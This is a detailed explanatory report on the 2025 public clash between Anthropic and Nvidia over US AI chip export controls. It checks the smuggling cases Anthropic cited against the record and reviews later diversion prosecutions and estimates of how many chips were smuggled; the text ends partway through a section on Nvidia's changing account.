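# The 2025 Anthropic–Nvidia clash over AI chip smuggling and export controls

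## The export rules of early 2025, Anthropic's submissions and Nvidia's reply

In the spring of 2025, the American companies Anthropic and Nvidia disagreed publicly over how tightly the United States should restrict foreign sales of AI chips, the processors used to train and run large AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, urged the government to keep its newest restrictions and tighten them, partly because smugglers were getting round the existing ones. Nvidia, which designs most of these chips, dismissed some of the smuggling stories as "tall tales". Nvidia held more than 80% of the market for graphics processing units, the type of processor that includes its AI chips, according to Fortune (2025). Anthropic relies heavily on Nvidia hardware to train its own models, according to CNBC's *Nvidia says Anthropic is telling ‘tall tales’* (2025).

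### From the first controls to the Diffusion Rule

US officials restrict AI chips to keep rival armies and security services from training powerful models. The rule at the centre of the dispute is the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls. In it, BIS listed its worries about China as faster military planning, better weapons design (including weapons of mass destruction) and mass surveillance. Chips are convenient to control because the most advanced models need very large clusters of them, whereas a finished model is a file that a thief can copy and send anywhere at once.

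In October 2022, BIS began requiring a licence to send China the most advanced chips and the machines that make them. In October 2023, it revised the technical limits, added other countries of concern, and extended the requirement to companies headquartered in those countries, wherever the purchase took place. Under these controls, Nvidia needed a licence to sell China the H100, its leading AI chip from 2022 to 2024. But a firm in an unrestricted country could still buy chips lawfully and send them on, a practice known as diversion. BIS cited public reporting that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries.

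The Diffusion Rule, which BIS published on 15 January 2025 in the last week of the Biden administration, was meant to close that route. BIS now required a licence for AI chips going to any country at all, and then wrote exceptions for three groups of countries, usually called tiers:

- Tier 1 was the United States and eighteen allies, among them Britain, Japan and Taiwan. Companies there could generally buy without a licence once they had certified that they would follow certain conditions.
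- Tier 2 was most of the world, from Switzerland, Poland and Israel to India and Yemen. Here BIS set caps.
- Tier 3 was China, Russia, Iran and other countries under a US arms embargo. The strict rules for them did not change.

BIS stated the caps in "total processing performance", a measure of computing power. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, converts them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power. It puts the cap for each Tier 2 country at 49,901 H100-equivalents in total up to the end of 2027. BIS could double a country's allocation if its government gave security assurances. A data centre operator that passed a demanding security review could install up to about 320,000 by the end of 2027. Small buyers could take up to 1,699 without a licence, and these did not count towards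 the national cap. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of these rules.

Before that date, the government also restricted sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to fit the earlier limits on sales to China. It told the company on 9 April 2025 that the H20 now needed a licence too, and on 14 April that the requirement would last indefinitely, as Nvidia (2025) disclosed in a securities filing. The government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nellis and Freifeld reported for Reuters, in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, that Nvidia at first expected a charge of $5.5 billion. Nvidia (2025) finally booked $4.5 billion.

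### What Anthropic asked for

Anthropic made two submissions. Anthropic (2025) sent the first on 6 March to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which was collecting advice for a national AI plan. Much of that letter deals with other matters, such as government testing of models, security at AI labs and electricity supply. On chips it contains four requests:

- Put the H20 under control. Anthropic conceded that the H20 was worse than the H100 for initial training. But it excelled at generating text, and newer training methods have a model produce large amounts of text and learn from the results.
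- Require agreements between governments. A country at high risk of smuggling would have to sign one before hosting data centres with more than 50,000 chips from US companies. It would align its export controls with the American ones, act against smuggling, and stop its companies from working with the Chinese military.
- Lower the no-licence threshold for Tier 2 buyers, which Anthropic put at 1,700 H100s.
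- Give BIS more money for enforcement.

The government acted on the H20 five weeks later. Nvidia's filing does not link that decision to Anthropic's letter, and officials cited supercomputers to Nvidia as their reason, which was not the reason Anthropic had given.

The second submission, Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), went to the Commerce Department on 29 April. It makes a much fuller argument, starting from compute, the computing power available for training and running models. Anthropic holds that a model's performance depends on its size, its training data and the compute used to train it, so whoever has more compute gets better models. Developers have acted accordingly, doubling the compute behind notable models about every six months since 2010.

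Anthropic also argued that China is short of computing power. It quoted Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, who named "the embargo on high-end chips" as his main constraint and said that Chinese companies needed twice the computing power for the same results, or up to four times when their less efficient use of data was included. Anthropic added that Huawei's newest AI chip delivered half as much computing per watt as Nvidia's GB200, and that only about a fifth of the chips produced for an earlier Huawei model were free of defects. It also cited figures from Epoch AI, a research group, showing that American labs were multiplying their training compute by five each year and Chinese labs by three, rates at which the gap widens by two-thirds annually.

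Anthropic read the Epoch figures as a sign that controls had slowed Chinese labs. This argument is weaker than its others because, by Anthropic's own account, the slowdown began in late 2021. BIS did not impose its first AI chip controls until October 2022, so those controls cannot have started it. Anthropic also admitted in a footnote that Epoch had varying confidence in its estimates for individual models and labelled one of them "speculative".

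Anthropic expected "powerful AI", meaning systems as able as Nobel Prize winners across most fields, as early as late 2026 or 2027, and thought that the first nation to build it would gain a decisive advantage. If that is right, a delay of a few months in enforcing a chip rule could matter a great deal, though it would matter much less if powerful AI is ten years off. Anthropic also argued that controls have more effect over time, because a country limited to today's permitted chips falls further behind with every new generation, and that such a country's training costs could be ten times higher by 2027.

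The April comment raised smuggling only after this, as one of two ways the lead could be lost. This is where it differed most from the March letter, which mentioned smuggling risks but gave no cases. Anthropic wrote in the comment that smugglers had hidden processors in "prosthetic baby bumps" and packed chips "alongside live lobsters", though judging by its title, the article it cited for the baby bumps was about Intel processors for ordinary PCs. It also mentioned 53,000 banned chips that had gone to China through a South Korean company, and a $390 million case in Singapore in which, by its account, prosecutors alleged that local firms had arranged to pass servers with Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. It cited reporting of several smuggling operations that regularly did deals worth more than $100 million, and said that Chinese firms were setting up shell companies in third countries "at a rapid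 pace".

Stockpiling also weakened the controls. Chinese firms had ordered $16 billion worth of H20s (1.3 million chips) before the licence requirement came in, on top of $12 billion worth shipped in 2024. Anthropic listed this, along with a rush of imports of chipmaking machines in 2023, under a heading about China's "established history of evading export controls". The heading overstates the case, since buying a product before a restriction takes effect breaks no rule. But the figures do support Anthropic's conclusion that the government should not pause the Diffusion Rule while revising it, since a pause would give buyers another chance to stockpile.

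Anthropic also warned in its comment that, unless foreign data centres were capped, cheap energy and subsidies would draw AI infrastructure abroad, as had happened with solar panels and batteries. This is an argument for industrial policy that has little to do with China's access to chips and does not depend on whether chips are smuggled.

The H20 was already under control, so Anthropic praised that decision instead of requesting it again. It made the same request for a lower no-licence threshold, and asked for better analysis and monitoring at BIS as well as more money. Under its proposals, agreements between governments would, among other things, let a well-secured Tier 2 country obtain more chips, so the package would loosen some controls as well as tighten others. Anthropic also wanted these agreements to cover remote access, in which a Chinese company uses chips in a foreign data centre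 over the internet. Its blog post of 30 April, *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), summarised the comment in about a page and kept the smuggling examples involving baby bumps and lobsters.

### The threshold in numbers

Anthropic described the no-licence threshold as a limit on orders. A buyer in a Tier 2 country could order just under 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million, without government review. In the blog post, Anthropic also warned that people could make "multiple purchases just under this limit" to avoid scrutiny.

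The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), however, had set the limit per buyer. Section 740.29 of the rule allowed each "ultimate consignee", meaning the company that owns the chips, 26.9 million units of total processing performance per calendar year, counting shipments from all sellers together. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75* (2025), a US government notice to exporters, gives the same terms, "per end user, per calendar year". A single company therefore could not lawfully place one order after another just under the limit. The seller also had to ship directly to the buyer, without a distributor, and obtain a signed certificate that the buyer was still within its allowance. BIS did not review these exports in advance, but it was to receive the certificate within 30 days of the export.

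That leaves the option of splitting a purchase among several companies. Suppose a buyer in China wants 17,000 H100s, about $400 million worth:

17,000 chips ÷ 1,700 chips per company per year = 10 companies

With the more exact allowance of 1,699 chips per company, ten companies would fall ten chips short, and the buyer would need an eleventh. Because the allowance renewed each January, five or six companies would be enough if each bought once in December and again a few weeks later. All of them would have to conceal their ownership, because BIS denied the exception to any firm with a Chinese parent. Each would also need a willing seller and $40 million for every full allowance it used.

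So the gap was real for a well-funded operation that could set up shell companies, as Anthropic said Chinese firms were doing, but it was narrower than the blog post implied. A lower threshold would have made the scheme more laborious. At 500 chips, the same buyer would need 34 companies. Anthropic did not propose a number but wanted the End-User Review Committee to choose one. Export Compliance Daily's *AI Firm Calls on Trump to Tighten Chip Controls* describes the committee as the interagency group that rules on trade blacklists and on pre-approved data centres. The number of chips allowed was also set to fall as chips became more powerful, because BIS had fixed the allowance in computing power. By the conversion CSIS used, 1,700 H100s equal about 740 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, or fewer than 450 of the GB300s due after them.

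### Nvidia's answer

Nvidia replied on 1 May in a spokesperson's statement to CNBC. "American firms should focus on innovation and rise to the challenge," the spokesperson said, dismissing as "tall tales" the idea that anyone had hidden "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" under a fake pregnancy belly or among lobsters. The spokesperson also said that China had half of the world's AI researchers and capable experts throughout the industry, and that "America cannot manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI."

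Nvidia disputed only one factual claim here, the one about hiding places. Its spokesperson offered no view on whether shell companies were buying chips for China, whether anyone had diverted servers through Singapore, or whether the no-licence threshold was too high. Even if the anecdotes about baby bumps and lobsters are absurd, chips could still be diverted on a large scale by freight and with false paperwork. Anthropic's spokesperson did not defend the anecdotes, but told Nolan (2025), in *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling 'tall tales'*, that "national security is bigger than the interest of any single company", and pointed to the "well-documented issue of shell companies, smuggling, and other illegal loopholes".

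Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had been in Washington the day before. "China is not behind," he told reporters (King and Hordern, 2025, *Nvidia CEO urges Trump to change rules for AI chip exports*). He then qualified this, saying China was "right behind us" and the two countries were very close. He praised Huawei's computing and networking technology and asked the Trump administration to speed up the spread of American AI technology abroad. He spoke more starkly to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Nolan reported. He said China had already become closed to the American chip industry, and if the Diffusion Rule took effect without significant changes, Nvidia would have to "similarly retreat from the rest of the world" and leave those customers to Huawei.

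Anthropic and Nvidia both regard China as a serious competitor, but they disagree mainly about the strength of its chip industry. Anthropic thinks Chinese chips are poor and scarce enough for withholding American chips to work, while Nvidia thinks Huawei is good enough to take any market that American firms give up. Analysts at CSIS agreed with Anthropic about the short term, putting Huawei at least one to two generations behind in both performance and manufacturing capacity. But they shared some of Nvidia's worry about the longer run. They argued that Tier 2 governments would resent a rule designed to keep them a generation behind, and might move towards building their own AI industries outside American control.

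In January, Nvidia had published a more detailed objection to the rule than its May statement. Ned Finkle, its vice president of government affairs, called the rule a "regulatory morass" of more than 200 pages, drafted in secret and without proper legislative review. He argued that it would let officials rig market outcomes and would weaken American competitiveness while doing nothing for security, and that the United States had won its lead by competing and by sharing its technology with the world. Finkle did not mention smuggling or diversion, which BIS had given as a main reason for licensing sales worldwide.

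He also complained that the rule would reach technology "already widely available in mainstream gaming PCs". The complaint had some basis, since BIS defined the controlled chips by computing power and the most powerful gaming cards can exceed such a threshold. But in the same rule BIS extended an existing licence exception for chips that manufacturers neither design nor market for data centres to every destination outside the embargoed group, so the practical burden on a gaming card sold in Poland or Brazil would have been small.

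### The withdrawal of the rule

The Diffusion Rule never took effect in practice. On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule (Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025; the law firm Akin Gump, *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, 2025). Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told his enforcement officials not to apply it. A regulation formalizing the rescission was to follow, as was a replacement rule.

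BIS said the requirements would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new paperwork, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Nvidia had complained about the effects on innovation and companies since January, while the concern about foreign relations was closer to the think tank's. BIS did not address Anthropic's warning that any pause would invite stockpiling, but on the same day it issued guidance to US companies on protecting their supply chains against diversion, and warned of the consequences of letting American chips train Chinese models. The older controls on sales to China stayed in force, though the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) relaxed its policy the following January and began to consider licences for certain chips case by case.

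## The smuggling cases Anthropic cited, checked against the record

Anthropic cited five pieces of evidence for smuggling in its April comment: two customs seizures, a Korean customs case, a fraud prosecution in Singapore and a news report about very large deals. All five have some basis in fact, but in three of them the goods were not AI chips. Anthropic also wrote that the people behind the two seizures wanted "to circumvent export controls", and that the wider pattern showed how much Chinese AI depends on American computing power. Both claims depend on what the goods were.

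### The fake belly and the lobsters

On 25 November 2022, customs officers in the mainland Chinese city of Zhuhai stopped a woman arriving from Macau. She said she was five or six months pregnant, but one officer thought her belly looked more like a third-trimester pregnancy, according to Bloomberg's *Woman With Fake Baby Bump Caught Smuggling Computer Chips Into China* (2022). The belly was a silicone prosthetic, and she had taped 202 processors and nine iPhones underneath it. Judging by the photograph, the processors were Intel's 12th-generation desktop models. *Smuggler Hid Over 200 Alder Lake CPUs in Fake Silicone Belly* (Liu) ranked these among the best for gaming. Their computing power is far below the threshold of the October 2022 US controls, and Intel sold them openly in mainland China.

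The second seizure took place on 28 April 2023 at the Hong Kong end of the bridge to Zhuhai and Macau. Customs officers stopped an outbound private car, supposedly empty, and found about 280 kg of live lobsters and 70 "high-value computer display cards" in the boot (Hong Kong Customs, 2023). They arrested the two men in the car. Customs valued the lobsters and cards together at about HK$600,000, or $76,500.

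Hong Kong Customs did not name the model of the cards. Tom's Hardware's *Smugglers Hid 70 Graphics Cards Among 617 Pounds of Live Lobster* reports that The Register suggested they were Nvidia Quadro K2200s, an entry-level model with 4 GB of memory. Nvidia launched the K2200 in 2014, and PC Gamer's *Two men are facing jail time after trying to smuggle GPUs* puts its price at $160. Seventy would cost $11,200, so the lobsters would account for most of the total.

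That identification comes only from press reports, but the customs valuation supports it. The A100, Nvidia's leading AI chip before the H100, typically cost about $10,000, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Underground Network* (2024), an investigation of the Chinese grey market. Seventy A100s would have been worth about $700,000, nine times the official value of the cards and lobsters combined.

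The smugglers in both cases were probably trying to avoid tax. Mainland China charges 13% value-added tax on most goods, while Hong Kong and Macau charge none. Xfire, a gaming site, puts the difference between Hong Kong and the mainland at up to 15%. If the 202 Intel processors cost $300 each, avoiding the tax would have saved about $7,900.

The iPhones in the fake belly support this reading, since no US control kept iPhones out of China. Bloomberg explained that people smuggle them because import taxes make them more expensive on the mainland, and TechEBlog's *China Customs Woman Smuggle Intel CPUs Fake Pregnancy* gives the same reason for the processors. Bloomberg also linked the arrest to an underground chip market that emerged during the global shortage of 2020 and that US restrictions later disrupted further. But those restrictions did not cover gaming processors.

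Smugglers were also using these methods before any AI chip controls existed. *A Smuggler Was Caught With 102 iPhones Strapped to Her Body* (Reisinger, 2017) describes a similar arrest by Chinese customs. Digital Trends reported that in March 2022, seven months before the first controls, officers at the same Zhuhai crossing noticed a man walking oddly and found 160 processors and 16 phones taped to his calves, waist and abdomen.

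Tax explains the lobster case less well. The tax on $11,200 worth of cards is about $1,500, a small reward for risking up to seven years in prison, and PC Gamer wondered why anyone would smuggle cards that old. It also thought the men were probably heading for Macau, where they would have had no sales tax to avoid, but The Register thought they were bound for the mainland. Export controls explain the case even less, because a Chinese buyer needed no US licence for a K2200. The cards may have been a sideline to a much more valuable load of seafood.

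### South Korea's 53,000 chips

The Korean smugglers evaded export controls, but not the ones on AI chips. Between August 2020 and August 2023, an electronics dealer smuggled about 96,000 American communications chips to China, according to Asia Business Daily's *Domestic Dealer Company Smuggling 'Semiconductor IC Chips' to China Caught by Customs*. About 53,000 were "strategic items", which need a Korean export permit because they could be used in weapons. Seoul customs referred the dealer's chief executive and a director to prosecutors.

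Anthropic's source for the case was Tom's Hardware's *Chip smuggling operation that sent 53,000 banned American chips to China*, which describes the goods as chips that convert analogue signals to digital. Such a converter turns a radio signal, for example, into numbers that a computer can process. It does not train AI models. The price alone should have raised doubts:

$12 million ÷ 53,000 chips = about $226 per chip

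An H100 cost roughly a hundred times as much. Korean customs valued the controlled chips at 11.8 billion won, which was closer to $9 million at early 2024 exchange rates, so the real price may have been even lower. The smuggling also began more than two years before the United States first restricted AI chips.

Anthropic accurately called these "banned American chips". But most readers of a comment about AI chips will assume the 53,000 were AI chips, and that many H100s would have cost $1.3 billion. A shipment of signal converters also cannot show that Chinese AI depends on American computing power, which is what Anthropic concluded from its examples.

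The dealer's method is more relevant to the Diffusion Rule than the chips themselves. The official distributors in Korea required importers to confirm the final user and promise not to re-export. The dealer had a telecoms equipment developer order more chips than it needed, then flew the surplus to China over 144 trips, in small packages disguised as samples. A signed promise therefore worked only if the buyer was honest, and the same was true of the certificates for small orders under the Diffusion Rule.

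### Singapore and the DeepSeek claim

The Singapore case is by far the largest of the four specific cases, and the only one that probably involves AI chips. Police made arrests on 26 February 2025, and the next day prosecutors charged three men, Alan Wei, Aaron Woon and Li Ming, with fraud by false representation. Two weeks later, prosecutors told a court the case involved transactions worth $390 million, according to The Edge Malaysia's *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves US$390m of transactions* (2025). Prosecutors accused the men of deceiving Dell and Super Micro, two American server suppliers, about where the servers would end up.

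Anthropic was wrong to say that prosecutors had named DeepSeek as the recipient. In the Reuters story that Anthropic cited, which The Edge Malaysia also ran, prosecutors mention only servers supplied to Malaysia. Singapore media had linked the case to DeepSeek. One of those outlets, the broadcaster CNA, did not disclose how it got the information, Fortune (2025) noted. DeepSeek and its parent company have said that they used A100s and H800s (another Nvidia chip) bought before the United States cut off access to each.

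K Shanmugam, Singapore's home affairs and law minister, had already answered a question about DeepSeek on 3 March (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam*, 2025). He knew the servers had gone to Malaysia. He said there was some basis for assuming they had then gone elsewhere, but he did not want to speculate. He said only that the servers "may contain Nvidia chips" and may have contained items under US export controls.

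Prosecutors have since widened the case considerably. The fullest account is the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026), issued on 1 July. Wei, Woon and a third executive, Jenny Lim, ran three companies known as the Aperia Group. The police allege that between November 2023 and February 2025 they told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers. Li allegedly told Super Micro that his own company, Luxuriate Your Life, would keep its servers and lease them out. The police also accuse Wei of putting S$38 million of criminal proceeds towards a S$55 million house. The statement does not mention China, DeepSeek or Nvidia.

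On 13 November 2026, prosecutors charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, with 41 offences, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). Two companies where he held senior posts had allegedly acquired 917 servers from one of the Aperia companies in 41 transactions. If so, Aperia was not the end user of those servers, and the police have traced them one step further, but they have not publicly traced them to China. Five people and six companies now face charges. Lawyers for Wei and the Aperia companies told Alkhatib that their clients will contest all of their charges (*Nvidia chips case*, 2026).

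The number of chips involved is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) divides the $390 million into $250 million for Aperia and $140 million for Li, and estimates that the money bought about 15,600 H100s. The November charges fit the Aperia figure fairly well, because 917 servers would be worth $275 million at $300,000 each, roughly the grey-market price of an eight-chip server in 2024.

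The press still connects the case with DeepSeek. Tan (2026), in *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case*, wrote that it came to light after a US investigation of DeepSeek, but Shanmugam had said it began with an anonymous tip that did not come from any government. A trial may not settle the connection, because Singapore is prosecuting fraud under its own law. The court has to decide whether the accused made false statements to the suppliers, and it could convict them without establishing where the servers finally went.

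### Deals above $100 million

Anthropic took its claim that smugglers "regularly" made deals of this size from The Information, a technology news site. Epoch AI lists three brokers who reportedly handled deals on that scale. One sold about 2,000 chips for $103 million, another 2,400 for $120 million and the third 4,800 for $230 million. The $120 million order, for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances, was large enough that Nvidia's rules required its staff to inspect the installation in person.

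These figures support Anthropic's claims that the deals were large and that there was more than one operation. They give weaker support for "regularly", because the list has only one figure for each broker. They also come from journalists' investigations, which no court has tested. Smaller trades were common too. Many of the sellers The Wall Street Journal interviewed in 2024 handled dozens of chips a month, and a Singapore broker known as "Brother Jiang" said he avoided big orders because they were too conspicuous.

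The prices are good evidence that the chips were smuggled to get around export controls. In all three deals the buyers paid around $50,000 a chip, about twice the usual price of an H100. The Journal's sellers were asking less in mid-2024, at $32,400 for an H100 and $22,500 for an A100, but the A100 price was still more than double the usual one. Avoiding sales tax lets a smuggler undercut lawful sellers by 13% at most, whereas these buyers were paying far more than the lawful price, which makes sense only if they could not buy the chips lawfully.

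### "Tall tales" and "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics"

After Nvidia dismissed the anecdotes in May 2025, some of the press defended Anthropic. TechSpot pointed out that customs officers had photographed both cases, and found it confusing that Nvidia would call them tall tales. The seizures did happen, but a photograph of Intel processors does not show anyone evading controls on AI chips. TechSpot itself suggested that Nvidia might defend its statement by saying the chips were Intel's.

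On the evidence, Anthropic described two real events but got the motive wrong. A better example had appeared in The Wall Street Journal in July 2024, nine months before the comment. The paper reported that a 26-year-old Chinese student in Singapore packed six of Nvidia's advanced AI chips in his luggage before flying home for a holiday in the autumn of 2023. Each was about the size of a Nintendo Switch, and nobody at the airport stopped him. A college acquaintance had asked him to bring them because of the US restrictions, and he earned $100 a chip. Lawyers the paper consulted said he broke no law in Singapore. Epoch AI counts the six chips as 1.9 H100-equivalents, which suggests they were A100s, worth about $60,000 in total at the usual price.

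The student's case is also the best evidence against Nvidia. The company's statement is correct if read narrowly, since nobody has shown that the fake belly or the car carrying lobsters contained an AI chip. Its spokesperson also implied that AI hardware is too bulky for a courier to hide, but that depends on whether the hardware is a full server or a plug-in card. Nvidia's eight-chip server, the DGX H100, weighs about 130 kg, but an H100 plug-in card weighs a little over a kilogram, so six of them weigh less than many travellers' suitcases.

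However, couriers could not have moved chips on the scale of the Singapore case. At six chips a trip, 15,600 chips would take 2,600 trips. Large quantities travel in servers, and the weight Nvidia mentioned does not prevent that. If each of the 917 servers in the November charges weighed as much as a DGX H100, together they weighed about 120 tonnes. According to the police account, the accused ordered the servers from well-known suppliers and falsely stated who would use them, so they had no need to hide the hardware.

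## The scale of smuggling found since, and Nvidia's changing account

False paperwork works because an AI chip usually changes hands several times before anyone uses it. Tom's Hardware explained in December 2025 that Nvidia sells most of its data centre chips through distributors and other partners rather than directly to the companies that use them. Server makers such as Super Micro, Dell and Lenovo build the chips into servers, which they sell to distributors, data centre operators, or cloud companies that rent out computing power.

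The smuggler usually joins this chain as a buyer. A company in a country that can import American chips, often in Southeast Asia, orders servers and declares itself the end user. It then passes them to brokers, who sell them to companies in China. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, described two versions of the scheme in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). In one, shell companies buy small quantities from resellers and re-export them. In the other, a cloud company with real data centres buys in bulk, keeps some chips and sends on the rest. The cloud company is harder to catch because it has working servers to show an inspector.

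Some sellers catch the fraud. According to US authorities, three people tried to buy 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023 using fake end-user papers and phony buyers in Thailand. Gerut (2026) reports in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* that one company's compliance checks stopped the order and a second attempt also failed. Lenovo did not catch the fraud in another case. A company called Hao Global agreed to buy more than 7,000 advanced Nvidia chips from it for about $160 million, and Lenovo told The Wire China that the buyer had falsified its identity and paperwork. The man behind the purchase took a plea deal, according to which 1,776 chips are believed to have reached China.

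### The Super Micro indictment

The largest case so far became public in March 2026. US prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, and two others with using a Southeast Asian company as a front for Chinese buyers, according to Fortune (2026). The company, identified in the indictment only as Company-1, allegedly bought about $2.5 billion of servers from 2024 onwards.

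eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers* sets out the alleged route. Workers assembled many of the servers in the United States. Super Micro shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan and then to Company-1. A logistics firm took off the original packaging, put the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Prosecutors also allege that the defendants filled a warehouse with thousands of replica servers to fool the government's auditors.

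The $2.5 billion is the value of everything Company-1 bought. The indictment gives a figure for shipments to China only for late April to mid-May 2025, when servers worth more than $510 million allegedly went there (*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026)). Prosecutors also say that Company-1 had no room to store or use so many servers and that most of them went to China. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth of servers reached China. It estimates that the whole purchase contained about 80,000 chips, so $510 million worth would contain about 16,000.

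During those weeks, Anthropic told the Commerce Department that smugglers had hidden chips in prosthetic baby bumps and packed them with live lobsters, and Nvidia dismissed these accounts as "tall tales". Neither company could cite the case, which prosecutors disclosed ten months later. If the allegation is true, smugglers were already moving AI servers by the thousand, a far larger scale than the courier smuggling the companies were arguing about.

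Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor and one of the defendants, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods out of the United States, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it does not establish how much reached China or what Liaw did. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, whose independent directors hired a law firm to investigate.

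### Megaspeed and the 50,000 missing chips

The evidence against Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, is weaker, because it comes from counting chips and nobody has publicly traced one to China. Between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion or more. When Nvidia inspected Megaspeed's sites, it catalogued equipment containing about 86,000 chips. Bloomberg reported both figures, which Epoch AI quotes.

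Smuggling would explain the difference of 50,000, but so might slow installation. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has said that servers often sit in boxes at data centres for weeks or months. In December 2025, Nvidia told Bloomberg that it had checked further warehouses holding the missing hardware, but did not say how many chips it found there. Nvidia had told Washington that it visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). Bloomberg also found that the number Nvidia gave US officials for chips sold to Megaspeed through hardware partners was 50,000 too low.

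Nvidia says it banned all sales to Megaspeed in June 2025, but Malaysian trade records show Megaspeed importing at least 17,544 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, worth $787 million, that November. Nvidia's spokesman said that the ban remained in place and that the Commerce Department had since allowed Nvidia to send parts and replacement components. That permission would not obviously cover so many chips, although Megaspeed could have bought them from another seller.

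The US government has confirmed a criminal investigation into Megaspeed. The Commerce Department began looking into Megaspeed in 2024, asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and sent agents to the company's premises the following month. The Justice Department then took the lead (The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026)). Malaysia is also investigating whether a Megaspeed subsidiary re-exported AI hardware, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has announced an audit of its inventory, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

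### Estimates of the total

CNAS published its estimate on 11 June 2025, six weeks after Nvidia's reply to Anthropic. Its researchers had reports from six news outlets and 132 online listings for controlled chips in China. The stock stated in the listings implied about 100,000 H100s, but the researchers called this data patchy and probably unreliable. They estimated a total by repeatedly simulating the two schemes described above, each time drawing the number of front companies, the size of their orders and other unknowns at random from plausible ranges. The median result was 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At the median, smuggled chips would account for about a tenth of the training compute that China acquired that year.

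In April 2026, Epoch AI published a median estimate that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the AI compute in China. Epoch estimated the total in two ways, once from chips leaving the lawful supply chain and once from chips reaching buyers.

For the diversion estimate, it added up the publicly alleged cases, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then reduced the figure for allegations that might be false and for chips that might never have arrived, and raised it for smuggling that nobody had detected. The last adjustment matters most. Suppose that 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really reached China. The total then depends on what share of smuggling has come to light:

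150,000 ÷ 80% = 187,500

150,000 ÷ 25% = 600,000

150,000 ÷ 10% = 1,500,000

Epoch used a median of 25% and a range of 10% to 80% for the share of chip smuggling that comes to light (a footnote gives 60% as the upper end). Nobody has measured this rate for chips, so Epoch drew on research into tax evasion, where about 25% comes to light, and corporate fraud, where 33% does. It expected a higher rate than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. Its diversion estimate was 530,000, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

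For the resale estimate, Epoch multiplied the number of grey-market sellers in China (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (204 to 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who bypass these sellers. This gave an estimate of 700,000, with a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch then averaged the simulated results from the two methods, giving more weight to the diversion method because indictments contain specific quantities.

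The combined range looks more certain than it is. Its lower end of 290,000 is higher than the lower end of either estimate only because the two were averaged. The two methods also rely on some of the same cases. Super Micro and Megaspeed account for nearly 90% of the alleged total of 282,000, which would fall to about 171,000 if Megaspeed's missing chips were found in a warehouse.

The CNAS and Epoch figures are closer than they first appear, because CNAS's 140,000 is a number of chips in one year, while Epoch's 660,000 is a measure of computing power over two years. Epoch's estimate in chips is 169,000 for 2024 and 280,000 for 2025. But this agreement is only weak confirmation, because Epoch took its ranges for sellers and their sales largely from CNAS.

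Trade statistics are more independent. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises a September 2026 comparison in which China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would produce such a gap, since the exporter has to hide the shipment from Malaysian officials but the importer has little to fear from Chinese ones. At the price per chip in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 100,000 chips. However, two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, and not every server contains AI chips.

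Searches of public documents have found far less smuggling. C4ADS (2026), an American research group that studies illicit networks, traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth $13.4 million in total, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. That is about 0.5% of the Super Micro sum. C4ADS says its figures almost certainly understate the trade because it counted only chips named in the documents.

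### From "no evidence" to "I do believe"

On 17 May 2025, sixteen days after the "tall tales" statement, Huang went further than his spokesperson and told Bloomberg News in Taipei, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion," in an interview that Fortune republished. His reasons were that Nvidia's newest systems weighed nearly two tons and that its customers knew the rules and monitored themselves.

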